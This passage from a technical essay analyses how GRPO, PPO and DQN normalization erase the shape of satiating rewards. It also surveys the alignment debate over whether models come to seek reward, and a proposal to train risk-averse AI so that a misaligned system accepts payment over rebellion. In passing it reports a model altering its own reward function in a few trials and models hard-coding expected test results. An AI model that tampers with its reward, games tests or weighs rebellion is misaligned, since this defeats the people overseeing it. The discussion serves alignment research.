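where $p$ is the group's success rate. At $\kappa = 2$, this factor is 1.78 for a group of eight with one success and 0.48 for a group with seven. So a setting that seeks risk among the answers to one prompt produces a satiating curve over success rates, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not.

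A negative $\kappa$ looks like an easy way to make a policy cautious, but it has two traps. With $\kappa = -1$ and the raw fault count as the reward, the formula becomes

$$A_i = \frac{u(x_i) - \bar{u}}{1 - \bar{u}},$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the group's average of the satiating reward $u$. The numerator is what a designer would hope for. But the denominator shrinks as the reviewer improves, and reviews that find 1, 2, 3 and 4 faults get the same advantages as reviews that find 9, 10, 11 and 12: −1.58, 0.05, 0.65 and 0.87. The satiation between levels is gone again. It survives if the designer puts $u$ into the reward itself, because the transform leaves very small reward gaps almost unchanged.

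The second problem is group size. In a group of two with a reward gap of $d$, the better response gets an advantage of $\tanh(\kappa d/2)/\kappa$, which is the same for $\kappa$ and $-\kappa$, so a cautious setting and its reckless counterpart produce identical updates. Take the earlier choice between a sure \$40 and a 60 percent chance of \$100, with the reward in hundreds of dollars and $\kappa = -3$. An agent with this attitude to risk would value the gamble at about \$28 and prefer the \$40. Yet in a pair with one sure choice and one gamble, the gamble's average advantage is +0.07, which favours the gamble. With groups of eight and a policy that gambles half the time, it is about −0.02, which weakly favours the sure sum. Using the square root of the money as the reward and subtracting only the group mean favours the sure sum on average at every group size.

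### What the ablations found

Three studies compared GRPO with and without the division by the group's standard deviation:

| Source | Reward | Measure | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* | Learned score | Win rate on chat prompts | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* | Right or wrong | Four mathematics tests | 23.4% | 23.5% |
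| Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* | Right or wrong | Harder school problems, 1.5B model | 87.1% | 84.2% |
| Ge and colleagues | Right or wrong | Training problems, 7B model | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| Wang | Task success | 140 household tasks | 42.9% | 57.9% |
| Wang | Success plus prediction reward | 140 household tasks | 0.7% | 52.9% |

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* attributes its results to noise. A reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If eight answers are about equally good, most of the differences between their scores are error, and the division scales those differences up to the size of real differences in quality. The division does little harm when the reward comes from a checker that compares final answers, because such a checker makes few errors.

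The explanation needs a small correction. Dividing a whole group by one number does harm by giving groups that are mostly noise as much influence as groups with real differences. It cannot change the ratio of signal to noise inside a group. The chat experiment had a KL penalty too, so removing the division also changed the balance between reward and penalty, which may account for part of the gain.

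Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. Their argument concerns the curvature of a prompt's success rate as the policy's weights change, not the curvature of the reward. Where the success rate curves sharply, a long step can overshoot. For a simplified policy with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that this curvature is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of the reward when the success rate is $p$. The variance is 0.25 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 0.0099 for one it solves 99 percent of the time, so the easier prompt can take a longer step. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens its step about fivefold relative to the other prompt's.

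If updating on one prompt also doesn't affect any other, their convergence guarantee is better with the division whenever the average standard deviation within prompts stays below 0.4. In their training runs, gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at first but became more coupled over time.

The gains on the small model look real. Ge and colleagues ran three seeds and trained every version at the learning rate that worked best without division. Dividing by the batch-wide spread gave an intermediate result of 85.3 percent. An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed consistent improvements in stability and convergence. The current version is more cautious, since the three schemes were statistically indistinguishable on the 7-billion-parameter model's training problems. In a single run on harder problems, division did score about 6 points higher on a held-out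 competition test.

This defence does not apply to satiating rewards, because it assumes that every prompt's reward is worth maximizing and concerns only how to do so quickly. Ge and colleagues point out that with eight rollouts and rewards of 0 and 1, the division can give one mixed group at most 1.5 times the weight of another. With $u$, it multiplies the relative weight of reviews that find 9 to 12 faults by about 3,000. A prompt also looks flat when its reward has satiated, so the adaptive step size lengthens the steps that the designer wanted to shorten.

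Wang's results are most relevant to designs with a small secondary reward, where the case against dividing within groups is very strong. Removing the division also helped when task success was the only reward, but this finding rests on one run without division. Two runs with division scored 40.7 and 48.6 percent.

On this evidence, dividing is a sensible default when the reward reliably marks answers right or wrong and accuracy is the only goal. Subtracting the mean alone is the better default for a graded reward whose sizes were chosen deliberately. This second recommendation relies more on algebra than on experiments, because none of the three studies used a satiating reward in training.

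### Retuning the learning rate

Removing the division makes the updates smaller. For reviews that find 1 to 4 faults, the advantages shrink by a factor of about 7. Under plain gradient ascent, a learning rate seven times higher would compensate exactly. Adam already cancels most of a constant change in scale, so a designer using it has to try several learning rates. Ge and colleagues tried five between 0.0000005 and 0.00005.

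If the KL penalty has become too strong relative to the smaller advantages, the remedy is to divide the advantages by a fixed constant or lower the KL coefficient. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it scales the effects of the reward and the penalty equally.

A change in step size can also look like an effect of shape. Yu and colleagues controlled for this by rescaling their risk-sensitive advantages to the same root-mean-square size as the mean-centred ones. The improvement remained, so larger steps could not explain it. Anyone comparing two normalizations can add the same control.

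### A test on stored rollouts

Before a long run, a designer can measure without training anything how much of the reward's shape reaches the advantages. The test needs a few hundred prompts with all their rollouts, along with each rollout's outcome, every reward term and the advantage the trainer used.

1. Run the trainer's own advantage code on the intended reward. The results should match the stored advantages. If they don't, the code contains a clip or a filter that the designer has missed.
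2. Run the same code on a linear reward, here the raw fault count.
3. Run it on a rank-only reward, which scores the worst outcome in a group 0, the next 1, and so on, with equal scores for ties.
4. Compare the three sets of advantages, first inside each group and then between groups.

Suppose four reviews of one program find 0, 1, 2 and 6 faults. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Faults found | Intended reward, $u(x)$ | Linear | Rank only |
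|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.63 | −0.99 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 1.34 |

The advantages in this group still reflect the curvature. Under $u$, the review with one fault is neutral and the one with two is clearly good, while the linear reward discourages both. The intended advantages have a correlation of 0.78 with the linear ones and 0.94 with the rank-only ones. If both correlations are close to 1 in most groups, the chosen curve makes almost no difference inside groups. Both correlations are always exactly 1 in groups of two and in groups with only two different outcomes.

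Between groups, however, dividing by the standard deviation removes the satiation. Suppose four reviews of another program find 8, 9, 10 and 14 faults, eight more each than in the first group. The average absolute advantage is 0.81 in both groups, although the reward differences in the second are about 3,000 times smaller. Without the division, the averages would be 0.31 and 0.0001.

PPO's critic has learned to predict the intended reward, so its predictions are a bad baseline for the other two versions of the reward. Using the batch's average return as the baseline for all three makes the comparison fair. For DQN, it is enough to apply the clipping rule to the stored rewards and check whether any two episodes swap rank.

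The designer should repeat the test on rollouts from later checkpoints, because groups that span a wide range of outcomes become rarer as the policy improves. The test also doesn't cover the steps after the advantage is computed, which are ratio clipping, gradient clipping and Adam. To find out whether the remaining difference changes behaviour, the designer has to do two short training runs, one with the intended reward and one with the linear reward.

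### What to log during training

A training run should log each group's standard deviation $s$ and the stabilizing constant $\epsilon$. If $s/(s+\epsilon)$ is near 1 in groups that should have satiated, dividing by $s+\epsilon$ is cancelling the satiation.

The share of zero-variance groups shows whether a hard cap is working. If each rollout reaches the cap with probability $q$, a fraction $q^G$ of groups should be tied at the cap. A much lower share suggests that another reward term is breaking the ties. Some ties are normal even without a cap. For right-or-wrong rewards, the expected share is $p^G + (1-p)^G$ at a success rate of $p$. Bay and Yearick calculated an average of 44 percent for groups of eight on their mathematics problems, and drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave a figure within two percentage points of that.

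It also helps to log groups whose attempts tie on the main reward but not on the total reward. In one of Wang's collapsing runs, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose to 100 percent and stayed there as the success rate reached zero.

The third quantity is the average size of the advantages before and after normalization. If the size before normalization falls during training while the size after it stays level, the updates no longer respond to satiation. The log should also record the spread of each reward term separately, since the term that the division is magnifying cannot be identified from averages. Wang logged only batch averages and so could not directly measure how much of the spread came from the prediction reward.

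### Which methods keep which part

In the table, "per step" means that a constant added to the reward has an effect on average only if the policy receives the constant at every step and can change the number of steps. The entries describe the learned values in DQN and the advantages in PPO and GRPO, before Adam rescales the update.

| Method | Level | Scale | Curvature | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
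| DQN, sign rule | Sign only | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| DQN, clip at ±1 | Kept up to ±1 | Kept up to ±1 | Kept up to ±1 | Kept up to ±1 |
| DQN with Pop-Art | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept in the values, but separate statistics per task even out the tasks' influence |
| PPO, advantages normalized over the batch | Per step | Lost, except against a KL penalty inside the reward | Kept within a batch | Kept within a batch |
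| GRPO, total reward | Per step | Lost | Kept in groups with three or more different rewards | Lost |
| GRPO with a hard cap | Per step | Lost | The cap survives; below it, as for GRPO | Lost |
| GRPO, each reward term normalized separately | Per step | Lost | Kept within each term of a group | Lost |
| Group mean, divided by the batch's spread | Per step | Lost | Kept within a batch | Kept within a batch |
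| Group mean only, or divided by a fixed constant | Per step | Kept, apart from the constant | Kept | Kept |
| RS-GRPO | Per step | Kept for small reward gaps | Kept, with an added bend set by $\kappa$ | Kept for small gaps, limited for large ones |

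## Whether the lost shape changes what a model comes to want

The formulas for DQN, PPO and GRPO determine how much of a reward's shape enters each update, but not what the trained model will favour in situations that training never covered. A designer who chooses a satiating reward often hopes that the model itself will stop seeking more once it has enough. Whether the model can learn to do this depends on how rewards turn into goals, which researchers dispute.

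### Turner's case against treating reward as a goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still won't have been rewarded for pressing it. It even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would strengthen button-pressing at the expense of collecting trash.

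Turner argues that trained agents will not mainly value their reward signal, and that a reward function is not a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are and expresses how much better one is than another. In a note added in 2023, he limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO, which improve a policy without planning through a model of the environment. The argument does not cover deep Q-learning, which is not a policy-gradient method.

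Turner argues that training selects for high reward and, equally, for whatever goes along with it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Humans mostly pursue things other than genetic fitness, even though evolution selected for it.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts the narrower claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximize its reward function. It adds that the people who design the algorithms do pursue reward, because they judge a method largely by the scores it reaches. For example, an engineer who keeps normalization because it raises scores has little reason to notice that it also removes satiation.

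### When training could produce a reward seeker

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a model understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever should earn reward will tend to outscore one of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He also argued that incomplete exploration would not make an agent want task completion instead of reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice.

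Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the order of events matters. Early in training, task completion and reward usually coincide, so an agent may come to want the task done. If it then becomes capable enough to foresee that an experience would change its goals, it can avoid that experience. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if reward always differs slightly from the intended goal, as it can with human raters. If an agent can nearly always do slightly better by predicting the rating than by doing the job, training keeps pushing it toward predicting the rating.

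The essayist Gwern objects that the claim fails even when limited to policy-gradient methods, because methods such as PPO and REINFORCE can train a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right lever gives 0. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the rewards. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can take its past rewards as input. If its training included many swaps, it will switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, with no change to its weights. This behaviour is hard to describe except as pursuing reward.

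Turner has since distinguished reward seeking from finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results into a program, which Turner considers common in language models. Turner regards reward seeking for its own sake as unproven, citing an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But since 2022 Turner has come to consider reward seeking more likely, because a language model learns the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward if they occur.

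### What each view implies for a satiating reward

None of these writers discusses a reward function that satiates as written but loses that property in the gradient, so what follows is inferred from their arguments and the update formulas.

Suppose Turner is right, and the code reviewer already finds nine faults in most programs. GRPO keeps strengthening whatever computations lead to a twelfth. If the designer subtracts only the group mean, the updates almost vanish, which leaves the reviewer's habits almost unchanged, including its habit of looking for more faults. The reviewer can learn to stop only if stopping sometimes scores better, for example because each extra fault carries a small penalty. Preserving the satiation would therefore limit how far training strengthens the search for faults, but it would not make the reviewer content with nine.

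If training produces a reward seeker instead, it matters a great deal whether the model pursues the satiating reward $u(x)$ or the raw count $x$. A model that pursues $u$ would give up finding a tenth fault for almost anything else. But $u$ rises with every fault, so both goals rank outcomes that are certain in the same order, and most training examples do not distinguish the two. The goals differ only over gambles and trade-offs, such as the choice between a review style that always finds two faults and one that finds ten half the time. Under GRPO with groups of two, each style gets the higher reward in half of the pairs that contain one of each, so the average update favours neither and does not penalize a model for pursuing the raw count. Dividing by the standard deviation in small groups can thus remove the evidence that would have taught the model to pursue $u$.

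A network like Gwern's would not avoid this by reading the raw rewards, because training would still strengthen ways of using those rewards according to the processed advantages. Deep Q-learning is simpler. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted return, so if the code clips the rewards, the agent pursues clipped rewards.

### A proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

One safety proposal depends on a model acquiring a satiating utility function. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AI systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value. Their target is

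$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the system's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. They mostly use $\alpha = 0.01$.

The purpose is to let humans buy cooperation cheaply from a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Suppose such a system thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. If it valued resources linearly, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. With $\alpha = 0.01$, its utility can never exceed 1, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. A 51 percent chance of receiving \$394 is worth slightly more. The deal fails if the system is more confident of winning than of getting paid, which Thornley and MacAskill expect of extremely powerful systems.

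They call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the system's choices between gambles do not depend on how rich it already is. Extra wealth changes its utility only by an affine transformation, which preserves the order of expected utilities. Because of the same property, GRPO pushed an experienced code reviewer as hard as a beginner, although the designer wanted the pressure to fade. The property is harmless here, because Thornley and MacAskill's proposal needs the curvature within each choice, and they would like a system to work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth. They stress that diminishing utility describes preferences between gambles and implies nothing about effort.

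### Grading a choice or rewarding its outcome

Thornley and MacAskill list many training methods, some of which need no reward, including training on a written constitution, on documents that describe AI systems as risk-averse, or on worked answers. In Resource Lottery Training, the developer offers the model a choice between real lotteries, such as \$4 for sure or a 50% chance of \$10, and trains it to choose according to the target function. The model then receives the winnings and can spend them, subject to vetting. Another method puts the model in an open-ended environment where it can make money, and rewards it according to the desired degree of risk aversion.

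They differ in how they depend on reward size. Thornley and MacAskill do not discuss normalization, and the last column of this table is an inference from the update rules.

| Method | What drives the training | Does reward size matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, documents or worked answers | The probability of the target text | No |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Which of two answers is better | No |
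| Reinforcement learning on graded choices | Whether the choice was right | No, for right-or-wrong grades |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | The utility of what happened | Yes |
| Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning | The task reward, with a matching payment | Yes |

When a grader uses expected utilities to mark each choice right or wrong, the ranking of rewards reflects the risk aversion, and the reward doesn't depend on the choice's random outcome. In every GRPO group that contains both choices, whatever its size, the right choice gets a positive advantage and the wrong one a negative advantage.

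Right-or-wrong grades only rank answers, but a designer can use them to convey a particular curve quite precisely by spreading them over several questions. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculate that an even chance of \$100 or nothing is worth about \$38 to an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$. The agent should therefore choose the gamble over a sure \$37 but choose a sure \$39 over the gamble. Only values of $\alpha$ between about 0.0091 and 0.0109 fit both answers.

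The questions have to distinguish a risk-averse agent from a risk-neutral one, though, and the \$4 lottery above does not. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an even chance of \$10 is worth \$4.88, so both agents should prefer the gamble to a sure \$4. At such low stakes, they would choose differently only if the sure sum were between \$4.88 and \$5.

Rewarding the sampled outcome is much more fragile. Take a cooperative option that pays \$394 with probability $p$, and a risky option that pays \$1,000 with probability $q$. In a GRPO group with one rollout of each, the risky option wins whenever it pays off. The cooperative option wins only if it pays and the risky one fails. The average update therefore favours cooperation only if

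$$p\,(1-q) > q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $q = 0.5$, even a guaranteed \$394 would only break even with the gamble, although their utilities are 0.98 and 0.50. As with the earlier choice between a sure \$40 and a gamble, larger groups reduce the problem and subtracting only the mean removes it. A developer who knows the probabilities can also avoid it by grading the choice instead of the outcome. In an open-ended environment nobody knows the probabilities, so the developer may only be able to reward the outcome.

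### What the experiments measured

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions with hypothetical prizes of up to \$100, then asked it to choose between a safer "Cooperate" option and a small chance of gaining an astronomical quantity of resources.

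| Training | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked answers | about 70% |
| Worked answers, including exact ties | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the network's internal signals while it runs. The effect held to some degree across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They rightly judge the result too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe, since even the best models took the wrong option in about 30% of cases.

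None of the four methods in the table uses the size of a reward, so the experiment doesn't show what normalization would do. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 percent of pairs. This figure measures only how accurately the model ranks reasoning, so a developer who used its scores in reinforcement learning would still have to check whether the sizes of the gaps between scores were meaningful.

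Other models may be more cautious than the untrained baseline suggests. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums, meaning how far below its average payoff a model values a gamble. Qwen3 8B stayed close to risk-neutral at every level of stakes. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had premiums of about 5 percent at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 percent at \$10 million. The study does not establish whether this caution comes from human writing in the training data or from later alignment training. Either way, it is far weaker than the caution the proposal aims for. An agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ would value an even chance of \$10 million at about \$69.

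### Paying a model in step with its reward

Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning (PARL) tries to teach risk aversion during ordinary training, without changing the reward function. The developer pays the model at each step and shows it the amount. Leaving out discounting, a model with wealth $A$ that earns reward $r$ receives the payment $P$ for which

$$u(A+P) - u(A) = \beta r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{1 - \beta r e^{\alpha A}}.$$

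Here $\beta$ is a scale factor, unrelated to the KL coefficient. The utility gains over an episode sum to $\beta$ times the total reward. Expected utility and expected return therefore rank all policies in the same order, and Thornley and MacAskill conclude that every step toward higher return is also a step toward the target utility.

The payment curves the opposite way from the utility function. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.4$ and no initial wealth, a reward of 1 brings \$51 and a reward of 2 brings \$161. A sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing have the same expected reward, but the gamble has an expected payment of \$80. A policy that treats the two as equal therefore gives up \$29 on average for certainty. A reward of 2.5 would require an infinite payment, so the method needs caps on reward and wealth and a small enough $\beta$.

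The proof concerns expected return, which small-group GRPO does not reliably raise. With groups of two, the average update favours a 60 percent chance of 1.5 over a sure reward of 1, although the gamble's expected return is only 0.9. Training would then teach the model to take risks with its payments, which is the opposite of what the designer intends. Basing the payments on the normalized advantages would not solve this, because the model sees each payment before the group's mean and standard deviation can be computed. The proof still holds on average if training subtracts only the mean. PPO's batch-wide divisor should also distort the update less, since one rollout usually has little effect on it. These are again inferences, and PARL is so far a proposal without published experiments.

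Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that PARL has no effect on risk attitudes if only two returns are possible, because every agent then maximizes the chance of the higher one. They suggest relying on length penalties and other adjustments, or letting the model bet on its own success. Both make more than two returns possible, but GRPO with groups of two would still reduce each comparison to a win or a loss.

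### What a model can learn from being told its payoffs

Clipping and normalization don't alter the dollar amounts that a language model reads, so the model can respond to those amounts in ways that the reward alone would not teach. Dhoot and colleagues wrote constitutions that describe a risk-averse agent in the first person, including the formula for its utility. With a constitution in the prompt, all four of their models chose much more cautiously. They then trained this caution into each model without a reward function, so there was no reward shape to lose. Each model learned to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that could see the constitution, until the caution persisted without the constitution in the prompt.

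This training used open-ended situations and excluded menus with numerical odds. Dhoot and colleagues also tested the models on questions outside the usual menu format, such as ones that used words like "likely" instead of numbers. The best Qwen models trained this way chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained with the methods of Zhang and colleagues. That result looks better than it should because it comes from the best of twelve constitutions, and on Gemma models the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and wrongly declined every good gamble close to the break-even point. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, although they weren't trained to.

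A model that reads the payoffs may not care about them. In PARL the payment is a fixed function of the reward and the model's wealth, so a network that ignored the payment line could earn just as much reward. Turner's point about red objects applies here, because training selects for risk aversion in dollars and equally for any other disposition that produces the same behaviour. Letting the model spend its pay may make the dollars matter to it, but only if spending them serves something it already pursues.

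Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training will still change the model's deeper goals. Suppose a model wants paperclips, values each one equally and knows that every dollar buys one more. If it is rational, it must be risk-neutral in dollars. Training it to be risk-averse in dollars must therefore change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality. They think the goals are most likely to change, because false beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance on other tasks. They recommend using real resources rather than points because a model could be satiated in points and still want unlimited paperclips. A model could likewise be satiated in reward and still want unlimited paperclips, even if the gradient reflects the whole shape of the reward function.

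The argument assumes that a model has one set of goals behind all its choices. If Turner is right that training strengthens particular computations, a model could instead learn a routine for answering lottery questions and otherwise behave as before. Dhoot and colleagues saw something like this when they asked models to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu. Models trained on menu questions often answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. These models had only chosen between hypothetical prizes, so the result does not test training with real payments, but it does show that a model can give risk-averse answers without being risk-averse in general.
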